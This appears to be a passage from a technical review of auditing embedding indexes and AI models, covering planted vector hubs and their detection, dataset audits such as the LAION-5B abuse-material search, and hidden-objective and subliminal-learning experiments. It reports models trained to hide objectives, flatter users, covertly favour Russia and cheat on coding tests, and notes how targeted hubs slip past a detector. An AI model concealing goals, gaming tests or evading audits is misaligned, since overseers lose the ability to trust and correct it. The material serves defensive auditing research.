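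Any of these checks could miss a vector that belongs to a similar text. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by giving every image the caption of a similar image, without changing any vectors. They measured what fraction of each image's 50 nearest neighbours had captions that were also neighbours of its assigned caption. Among pairs where two human reviewers both judged the new caption wrong, this fraction fell only from 0.256 to 0.197. The share of searches that ranked the assigned item first fell from 56.0% to 2.5%.

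The same thing could happen in a text index if a software error gave each passage the vector of the next passage in the same report. Every vector would be wrong, but each passage would still have neighbours on roughly the right subject, so a comparison of 50 neighbours might show little change. Weng and colleagues found that measures based on fewer neighbours respond more strongly to such swaps, so the auditor should use short neighbour lists. If the error instead attached vectors to texts from unrelated reports, average agreement would fall sharply across the affected part of the index, making the error much easier to spot than a single altered vector.

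Small alterations probably can't be detected. A shift of 5 degrees can change which passage ranks first, yet it may leave most of a vector's neighbours in place, and neighbour lists from different encoders differ by more than that even without tampering. Translating the stored vectors into the second encoder's space would miss such changes too, because the translation error is much larger than the shift.

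### Vectors that appear in too many searches

Planted hubs are easier to find, even with vectors-only access. A hub is an item that appears among the top results for an unusually large share of queries. Hubs arise naturally in high-dimensional spaces, but an attacker can also plant one to put a misleading passage in front of many users.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) compares planted hubs with natural ones. On a collection of captioned photographs, the planted hub was the top result 21,136 times and the strongest natural hub 102 times, a gap that is easy to detect. But on a collection of bird photographs with a different encoder, the planted hub appeared only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural one.

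*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that scans an index for hubs. It doesn't need the encoder, because it can use the index's own contents as queries. In the main tests, half of the 10,000 queries were randomly chosen stored vectors and half were cluster centres. The program finds the 20 nearest items to each query and counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.

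It then measures how unusual each item's count is. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a strong hub inflates both. The program uses the median instead, along with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the counts from their own median. In its usual form, the robust z-score for an item with count h is

z = (h − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

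Suppose ten items appear 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 200 times. The mean is 22.7 and the standard deviation is 59.1, so the last item's ordinary z-score is only 3.0. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the same item's robust z-score, with the standard 1.4826 scaling, is 133. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as a potential threat.

The second main measurement is cluster spread. The program sorts the queries into n groups by topic and calculates pᵢ, the share of an item's appearances that come from group i. The spread is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

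spread = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

With four topics, an item that appears equally often in all of them has a spread of 1, and an item with 97% of its appearances in one topic and 1% in each of the others has a spread of 0.12. A normal passage about mortgages should appear mostly in searches about mortgages, while a hub built to match every kind of query appears in searches on all topics. In the tests, these universal hubs had a spread of 0.92.

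A third measurement is whether an item keeps appearing after a little random noise is added to the queries. Hubs made by a sophisticated method lost less than 4% of their appearances, while hubs made by simply averaging vectors lost up to 68%. Habler and colleagues conclude that this stability test catches the averaged hubs, but the program gives higher scores to stable items, so it is unclear how the test would catch hubs that are less stable.

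### How well hub detection works

The detector's accuracy depends on how many items the auditor is willing to review, which Habler and colleagues call the alert budget. They planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in a text collection:

| Collection | Items | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Planted hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 5,010 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 |
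| Food-101 | 5,010 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 |
| MS-COCO (captioned photographs) | 5,008 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 of 5 |

On the image collections, the detector therefore had 90% recall at a 0.2% alert budget and 100% at 0.4%. These results are good, but they are based on only ten hubs, and finding nine of ten is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The paper also reports 100% recall on the image collections at a 0.1% budget, which can't be right, because the alert list at that budget has only five or six items and can't contain all ten hubs.

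The team that built the detector also built the test. They made the planted hubs with a published method that does not account for the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the detector works might evade it. Most of the team works for Cisco, and *Your models memory has been compromised*, a Cisco blog post by Chang, Habler and Narajala, describes the research as the technical foundation for part of a commercial product. An independent test with hubs designed to avoid detection would be much stronger evidence.

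Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to find. Their cluster spread was only 0.06, so measuring spread doesn't help. When Habler and colleagues mixed 10 of them with 15 harmless hubs that appeared in every kind of search, the harmless ones filled the review list and the detector found none of the targeted ones. It found all 10 when it used only queries from the targeted topic. An auditor who doesn't know which topic an attacker might have chosen should scan each cluster of the index separately and expect more false alarms in total.

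The method also needs most of the index to be genuine, because it uses the median as its reference for normal behaviour. Ranking items by z-score separated planted hubs from other items perfectly when the hubs made up 2% or less of a collection. At 30%, the AUC fell to 0.62 for computer code and 0.69 for medical abstracts, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

To estimate false alarms at a realistic scale, Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages in which they had planted nothing. All the passages scored below 10, whereas the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13–17. A cutoff of 10 would therefore have caught all those hubs and raised no false alarms in the scan. However, the hubs came from collections of about 5,000 items, and the scan did not test whether hubs planted among a million passages would also score above 10.

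An auditor with a large index should sample many more queries than one with a small index. With 10,000 queries and 20 results per query, an item in a collection of 5,000 appears 40 times on average. In a collection of a million passages, the average would be 0.2, so at least 800,000 passages would never appear. The median and MAD would both be zero, and the formula for z would divide by zero.

Most of the detector, including the counts, cluster spread, stability test and scans by topic, can use stored vectors as queries. Its accuracy still depends on how well those vectors represent what users search for. They may do so poorly if the missing encoder had a separate model for queries, as some of OpenAI's retired encoders did. The test for hubs that exploit the boundary between text and images needs both text and image queries, and an index of only photographs has no text vectors to sample.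 Vectors of past queries could help with both problems, so it is worth asking whether the owner logged them.

After the detector flags an item, the auditor has to decide whether it is a natural hub. With paired access, the auditor can read the item and the texts that retrieved it to judge whether it is relevant. In the bird collection, natural hubs appeared for up to 100 queries and were relevant to 28 of them on average, whereas a planted hub is irrelevant by design. With vectors-only access, the auditor can use only the size of the score, which may not be enough when the strongest natural hub appears half as often as a planted one.

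### Planted vectors that aren't hubs

A hub scan would probably miss a vector that someone had altered to rank first in a single search, as in the FAISS experiment. Such a vector might appear in only a few more searches than before, and Habler and colleagues note that attacks with low hit rates may escape detection. The auditor could look for passages whose neighbours in the index are unrelated to their text, but altering a vector by a few degrees might not move it far enough for this to work.

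Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also cite research showing that someone with write access can hide data in embeddings through small changes that preserve retrieval. Search results would look normal, so neither a hub scan nor a comparison of neighbours is likely to reveal the changes.

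## Dataset audits and what they need from embeddings

Auditors usually check whether a large collection contains medical records or illegal images by searching the items themselves. Only one of their five main methods depends on embeddings, so an auditor who has lost the encoder can still use most of them if the source items are available. Almost none of the methods work if the auditor has only the vectors.

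### Five ways to search a collection

Hash matching finds only copies of files that someone has already identified. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes an image, so it also finds altered copies, but it occasionally produces a false match. The auditor needs an outside list of known files and either the source items or hashes of them saved earlier. Vectors can also serve as fingerprints if someone embedded the known files before the encoder was retired, since the auditor can compare those old vectors with the index.

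A classifier predicts whether an item belongs to a category, so it can find material that nobody has listed. *MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, used three classifiers for explicit images and removed any image that at least one flagged. If each classifier missed 10% of explicit images independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. The real figure is probably higher, because classifiers tend to miss the same difficult images. A classifier that takes vectors as input is called a probe. If the property it detects is rare, most of its flags may be false.

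Seed-neighbour search starts from a known example, the seed, and retrieves the items with the closest vectors. The search needs the encoder only when the seed is outside the index, because indexed items already have stored vectors. Either way, someone has to look at the source items to confirm the results.

String counting searches text for patterns such as email addresses or card numbers. For images, software must first extract any text. The method doesn't work on vectors, and text reconstructed from them is too unreliable for counting.

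Finally, reviewers can read a random sample to estimate how common something is in the whole collection. They need only the sampled source items.

| Method | Source items | Stored vectors | Encoder | Examples already in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Yes, or saved hashes | No | No | No |
| Classifier on items | Yes | No | No | No |
| Classifier on vectors (probe) | Enough to label a training set | Yes | No | Yes, labelled |
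| Neighbours of a seed in the index | To confirm results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neighbours of an outside seed | To confirm results | Yes | Yes | No |
| String counting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random sample review | Only the sample | No | No | No |

### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. Each entry has a score for how likely the image is to be unsafe for work. LAION also published a vector for each image, computed with the public encoder CLIP.

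Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a statement from the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, the researchers had outside services fetch and check the images and did not view any of this material themselves.

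Thiel described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team began with the entries that LAION's classifier scored as most likely to be unsafe, and submitted their links to PhotoDNA. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images and could remove false matches. The team then used the confirmed images as seeds for a neighbour search and submitted the neighbours to PhotoDNA.

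PhotoDNA recognises only known images, so the team ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on images PhotoDNA hadn't matched. The Canadian Centre checked the highest-scoring ones. The team also compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

The neighbour search mattered because PhotoDNA accepted only about five links a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset:

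| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Seeds that PhotoDNA had matched | 27 |
| Neighbours retrieved | 2,773 |
| Neighbours still online | 1,954 |
| Further PhotoDNA matches | 88 |
| Distinct images among those matches | 43 |

About 4.5% (one in 22) of the neighbours still online were matches. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the team identified 3,226 suspected images across the whole dataset, of which outside reviewers validated 1,008. The suspected images amount to one in every 1.8 million entries, so these neighbours were about 80,000 times as likely to be matches as an average entry.

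The true number of abuse images in the dataset is unknown. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If those links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones did, a search that had to fetch each image would have missed 30% of the total. Thiel told Hendrix that he expected such images to disappear faster than others, and he guessed that the dataset contained two to five times as many as he had found. Even if it contained five times as many, they would have been about 16,000 times as common among the neighbours as in the dataset overall.

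A high success rate near the seeds doesn't mean the search found most of the abuse images in the dataset. An abuse image unlike any of the seeds could have been far from all of them, and so been missed.

### What would have survived the loss of CLIP

LAION calculated the safety scores with a classifier that works on CLIP vectors, but it saved the scores in the dataset, so they would still exist if CLIP disappeared. The neighbour search also relied on CLIP vectors, but the seeds were dataset entries whose vectors were already stored, so nobody had to run CLIP again. PhotoDNA, the exact hashes and the human checks didn't use the dataset's vectors, and Thorn's classifier ran on the images. The team could therefore have done the same audit without access to the CLIP encoder, as long as the images were still online.

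In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an audit that depended much more on the encoder. They searched LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, for pregnancy ultrasounds, which often show the patient's name, the hospital and the date. They embedded 22 example images and 100 written descriptions with CLIP, then retrieved every image whose cosine similarity to at least one query exceeded a threshold. They also trained classifiers on the CLIP vectors of images they had collected separately from the web.

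These searches turned up 833 pregnancy ultrasounds. Text-recognition software then found names, locations, dates and phone numbers on them. Without CLIP, Lohanimit and colleagues couldn't have embedded any of the 122 queries or the separate training images. An auditor in that position could find a first ultrasound by searching the captions for "ultrasound", use its stored vector to find more, and train a probe on the confirmed examples. This would probably work for ultrasounds whose vectors are close to those of images with informative captions, but might miss a group captioned only with family names.

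Neighbour searches that find nothing are harder to interpret. After filtering, *MONET* used another image encoder, DINOv2, to retrieve the 100 nearest neighbours of each image in a small set of explicit seeds. Manual inspection found no more harmful content, which *MONET* takes as support for its filters. This is decent evidence that few images similar to those seeds remain. But the dataset still had 118.6 million images, and even 50 seeds would retrieve at most 5,000, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of harmful image.

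### LAION's cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and 3,114 from Thiel. It had computed a hash for each image in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it didn't need to fetch any images for the comparison.

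This removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside reviewers had validated. The matches from the three sources add up to more than that (2,861), presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected material known to its partners, and says many are probably dead. It also argues that the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

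That argument is weak because hash lists can't count images that nobody had identified, and an exact hash misses a known image if the copy in the dataset differs by a single pixel. Only 1,714 entries matched the hashes from Thiel, even though he had studied the same dataset. The cleaned release is good evidence that LAION removed the exact copies its partners knew about, but it doesn't test Thiel's higher guess.

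Another problem with cleaning a public dataset is that anyone with both versions can see which links were removed. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, comparing the versions would have produced a list of links to illegal images. It also removed about 65 million entries that combined an unsafe score above 0.95 with suspicious keywords, which hides the illegal links among them. Anyone who publishes a corrected index after an audit may need to hide the removed entries in a similar way.

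### The CommonPool audits

DataComp CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, for personal information. The team searched captions, text within images, web addresses, metadata and faces. None of these searches required embeddings, so losing an encoder would not have affected the audit. Most of the audit would have been impossible without the images, and 21.4% of the links failed when the team downloaded the sample in April 2025.

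Hong and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's program for finding personal information, which flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of Presidio's detections were false, so they used it to choose items for manual review and counted only the items they confirmed.

A keyword search for résumés and cover letters produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 images were available. Removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents left 805. The team confirmed 168 of these by finding a public profile or news report that matched the name and at least three other details. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the estimate for the full dataset is 168,000, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval.

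That interval covers only sampling error. The count leaves out résumés without the keywords and people without a public profile. Counting all 805 documents would give a total of about 805,000, nearly five times as many, so the definition of a valid résumé affects the estimate far more than sampling error does.

Hong and colleagues also tested the dataset's face-blurring tool. In 100,000 random images, Amazon's face detector found faces in 1,445 where the original tool had found none. Manual review found human faces in 854 of these. The rest were drawings or false detections. Scaling this up to the whole dataset gives 100 to 119 million images with missed human faces, most of them small. The estimate assumes that images behind dead links contain missed faces as often as the others. If all 100,000 sampled images had working links, and images behind dead links are excluded, the central estimate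 falls from 109 million to about 86 million.

Some of the personal information was in the images' metadata. About 102,000 images had location tags, and 28.6% of the tags in a sample of 5,000 gave precise coordinates. If an image encoder reads only pixels, its vectors contain no information from these tags, so no search of an embedding index built from those vectors could find them.

A later audit, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), looked for signs that image and website owners had refused consent for scraping or AI training. It used English-captioned entries from the same 12.8 million and from a larger sample of 128 million to see whether results from the smaller sample held in the larger one. This is a useful check on extrapolation, although the larger sample includes the smaller.

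### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a share p of an index contains medical records. The chance that n randomly chosen items include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A reviewer who finds no medical records in n items can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean items, the bound is 0.03%, so an index of a million could still contain 300 medical records. If the reviewer finds exactly one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

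The chance of catching at least one of K planted items is

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

where N is the size of the index. This formula is very slightly approximate because the reviewer doesn't pick the same item twice. For 50 planted items in an index of a million:

| Items reviewed | Most that could be present if the reviewer finds none (95% confidence) | Chance of catching at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
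| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 39.5% |
| 58,000 | 50 | 95% |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the planted items they see, the chance of catching one in a sample of 10,000 falls from 39.5% to 33%, and the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If the planted items are altered vectors with harmless texts, a reviewer who reads only the texts will recognise none of them.

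Random review works well for common properties. At the rate in CommonPool, a random sample of 10,000 images would include about 85 with missed faces. Random review is impractical for rare properties. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,008 validated images in LAION-5B, a random sample would need about 17 million entries. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel's study covered more than 32 million. A random sample of that size would be expected to contain only five or six of the 1,008. The study found far more by concentrating on entries with high safety scores and the neighbours of known images. However, the results of a targeted search can't be scaled up to estimate a total, because the search covers the entries where the material is most common.

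### Clustering when there is nothing to read

An auditor with only the vectors has no files to hash, text to search or sample to read. Neighbour search still works, but the auditor has no known example to start from. That leaves clustering, which groups vectors that lie close together. A common method, k-means, starts with k points as centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

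Besides revealing near-duplicates and isolated groups, clustering can help the auditor decide which source items to request if the owner agrees to release a few. Suppose an index of a million vectors has 5,000 clusters, and the auditor requests two random items from each, for a total of 10,000. The benefit depends on where the 50 planted items are:

| Position of the 50 planted items | Chance of receiving at least one |
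|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 100% |
| Together in a cluster of 200 | 44% |
| In 50 different clusters of 200 | 39.5% |

In the worst case, sampling by cluster is no better than an ordinary random sample of the same size. It helps a lot in finding a batch of similar documents that the owner forgot to mention, but very little in finding items that someone has scattered through the index or given vectors that blend in.

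The clusters have no names. A tight group of 4,000 vectors might represent patient letters, blank pages, one company's invoices or documents in Portuguese. K-means uses only the distances between vectors, which don't show what the documents contain. To name the group, the auditor needs a source item, a label, a descriptive file name or a successful translation into a known encoder's space. A name that fits most of a cluster may not fit every item in it. If ten of the 4,000 documents are patient letters and the rest are invoices, reading two random items will reveal a letter only about 0.5% of the time, and the auditor will probably label the whole cluster "invoices".

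## Inspecting outputs compared with access to the weights

When an encoder is unavailable, an auditor can still examine the embeddings it produced. Language model auditors often face a similar restriction, because many developers let them submit prompts and read the answers but keep the weights private. Researchers disagree about how much these auditors miss, and some have tried to measure it by planting secrets in models and asking auditors to find them.

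### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls query access to a model "black-box access" and access to its weights "white-box access". Grey-box access falls between the two and includes some internal information, such as embeddings. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

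A main objection to black-box audits is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the auditor will probably never try that phrase. Queries can therefore reveal a failure but can't prove that none exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

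With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a few examples, to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Another option is to use a probe, a classifier that tries to predict something from the model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. They argue that if a probe couldn't tell whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence of even-handedness than a set of sample conversations. However, a stronger classifier might succeed where any given probe fails.

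In Casper and colleagues' comparison of methods, an auditor with only the weights can't evaluate the training data. They cite Thiel's audit of LAION-5B as an example of what data access can reveal. This is useful for an auditor whose encoder is gone, since the encoder's training data and documentation may have survived.

### What outputs and records can settle

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) accept that black-box audits have blind spots but argue that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. They regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. An output is direct evidence of what a system does, whereas a suspicious pattern in the training data may never have affected its behaviour. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the system's design.

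Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women to a hiring tool, which selects 300 of the men and 220 of the women. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. The auditor has shown, without seeing the weights, that the rates differ. The weights might help explain the difference, and the developer's records might show whether anyone knew about it.

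Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues depends largely on the claim being audited. Outputs are good evidence of how a system usually behaves on inputs the auditor can sample, but poor evidence that it never does something, especially if someone has hidden the trigger. Similarly, an auditor can use a labelled sample to show that about 2% of an index is medical, but not to show that nobody has planted a vector.

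An auditor without the encoder falls short of even Cen and Alur's minimum, because they can't submit new items.

### The hidden-objective experiment

Marks and colleagues tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to produce whatever it predicted the scoring system used in training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

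Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the behaviour. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This is weak evidence for the value of weights in particular. Teams had access to either both the weights and the training data or neither, so the training data alone might have been enough. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team with restricted access.

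### Larger tests with automated auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. The behaviours included flattering users and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

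The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | Queries | 58.0% |
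| The model writes the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | Queries | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activations to encourage honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%). They also require more control over the input format than a commercial service may allow.

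Five tools that used the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

An auditor with the weights can also run every query, so these results don't show that weights contain less evidence than answers do. Extra access can only hurt if it misleads the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases of this. For example, when they steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. On another model, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems. These were a clue to the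 model's planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent didn't make the connection. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

The benchmark doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the experiment by Marks and colleagues either, because none of its tools let the agent see the training data or fine-tune the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviours in controlled settings, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. An auditor can't do this with queries alone, but the method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

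Another benchmark, *Pando* (2026), distinguishes what the weights show from what a model will explain when asked. Its models make decisions by following planted rules, and an agent with ten example decisions has to predict new ones. When the models explained their rules truthfully, querying them did at least as well as every method that used the weights. A fair test of those methods therefore has to include models that give no explanation or a false one.

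All these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning on narrow data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can depend heavily on the training method, and that tools which work on planted behaviours may not help with behaviours that arise naturally. An auditor shouldn't treat 58% as the chance of finding hidden content in an embedding index.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

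Subliminal learning shows how much harder an audit can be when the auditor has a model's outputs but not the model. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

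Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it: one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A simple case shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let fine-tuning change the teacher's weights by a small amount t. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jt, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

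s = η JᵀJt

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is

s · t = η |Jt|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. The argument requires both models to start from θ₀, since a student with a different base would have a different J. It also has limits. It doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the trait, and it applies to a fine-tuned teacher, while most experiments use a teacher whose weights are unchanged and whose preference comes from a prompt.

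### How reliably traits transfer

Transfer is strongest between models with the same base. Cloud and colleagues found none when the bases differed, but in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal partly carries over between two models in the OLMo family but not between model families.

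A variant called phantom transfer transfers between base models more easily. Its teacher answers ordinary questions, and filters remove answers that mention the teacher's preferred subject. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, so the better transfer may come from clues a careful reader could notice.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable update to the weights instead of changing them all. In their tests, transfer peaked at a medium update size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in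 only 12.9% with no system prompt. The model's rate before training was 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues dispute the LoRA explanation. They chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each size of update and found that the smallest updates produced the strongest transfer. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest update named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Other ways of restraining training, such as penalising large changes to the weights, also increased transfer, so LoRA looks like one example of a broader pattern. An auditor who tested only one training recipe could easily conclude, wrongly, that a dataset was harmless.

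### Looking for the signal in the data

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the teacher's preference by reading the lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that none of its methods could identify the preference from the data alone, possibly because the numbers have no meaningful connection with the animal. An example of a meaningful connection would be a cat-loving model choosing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe's results point to accidental connections in the weights instead. When they added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared, the effect of training on the student's preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if meaningful associations carried the signal.

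The lists contain enough information to identify the preference, but reading it takes the right model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that makes the lists most probable. For a prompt p, the average loss on the teacher's outputs is

L(p) = constant + average relative entropy between the teacher's outputs and the outputs under p

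The teacher's real prompt makes the relative entropy zero, so it has the lowest loss. Hu and colleagues can't try every prompt, so their method, SALVE, learns a set of vectors that acts as a system prompt, asks the model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A comparison method, in which the language model GPT-5.4-mini read samples of the lists, proposed prompts and saw how well each one scored, named it in none of 20. Six other methods that used the base model's gradients also failed every time, so having the base model wasn't enough by itself. SALVE recovered the preference even from lists that had hardly changed the student, so a student that behaves normally is poor evidence that its training data are clean.

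### Looking for the signal in the weights

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, directly compared inspecting a student's answers with inspecting its weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the student's and measured how strongly the difference pointed towards the base model's representation of each of 30 candidate words. This method ranked the planted trait first for 25 of 30 students. Ranking the same candidates by how much more likely the student was to give them as answers put the trait first for at most 17.

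Inspecting the weights also worked well with a much longer list of 12,688 English words, ranking the trait first for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. This is good evidence that weights can reveal a trait that is hard to see in a model's answers, although the students in this comparison all came from one base model and had simple preferences for animals or colours.

STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, doesn't need a list of candidates. It fine-tunes the base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looks for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 along a direction for mathematical skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, but the variance is only 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing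 each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The auditor can then exaggerate the trait direction and see what the model starts to talk about. STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor has to check that the direction is meaningful.

### What this means for stored vectors

A stored vector is an internal representation published as an output, so auditing it falls between inspecting outputs and having access to the weights. The vector can reveal more about an item than a chatbot's written answer, and an auditor with labels can probe it directly. But an auditor without the encoder can't follow up with new inputs, which is how the agent in *AuditBench* made most of its discoveries.

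The number experiments support a general warning for index audits that a pattern can be unreadable in a model's outputs and still be recoverable by someone who has the model. An auditor who finds no planted signal without the encoder might have found one with it. The experiments' success rates don't carry over to index audits, because SALVE calculates how probable a text is under different prompts, and a file of vectors doesn't allow a comparable calculation.

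Subliminal learning could also affect an index indirectly, through the training of its encoder. Amjith and colleagues fine-tuned a model that handles both text and images on lists of numbers alone, then measured its internal vectors for unrelated photographs. For a trait such as cats, let d be the difference between the original model's average vector for cat pictures and its average for other animals. The shift towards cats is

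shift = (student's average vector − original model's average vector) · d / |d|²

where both averages are over the same unrelated images. A shift of 1 would mean that these images had moved the full distance from "other animals" to "cats". The vectors moved towards the trait in 53 of 56 students, by an average of 5.4% for animals and colours and 23.8% for patterns. The direction was the same whether the teacher loved or hated the subject.

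Much of this movement came from a nearly constant change to every image. If an encoder's final vectors shifted in the same way, the whole index would move together, leaving no untouched items for comparison. The formula also requires the original model's vectors for the same images. An auditor might have these if the owner kept an index from before the fine-tuning, but can't calculate them from the altered index alone.

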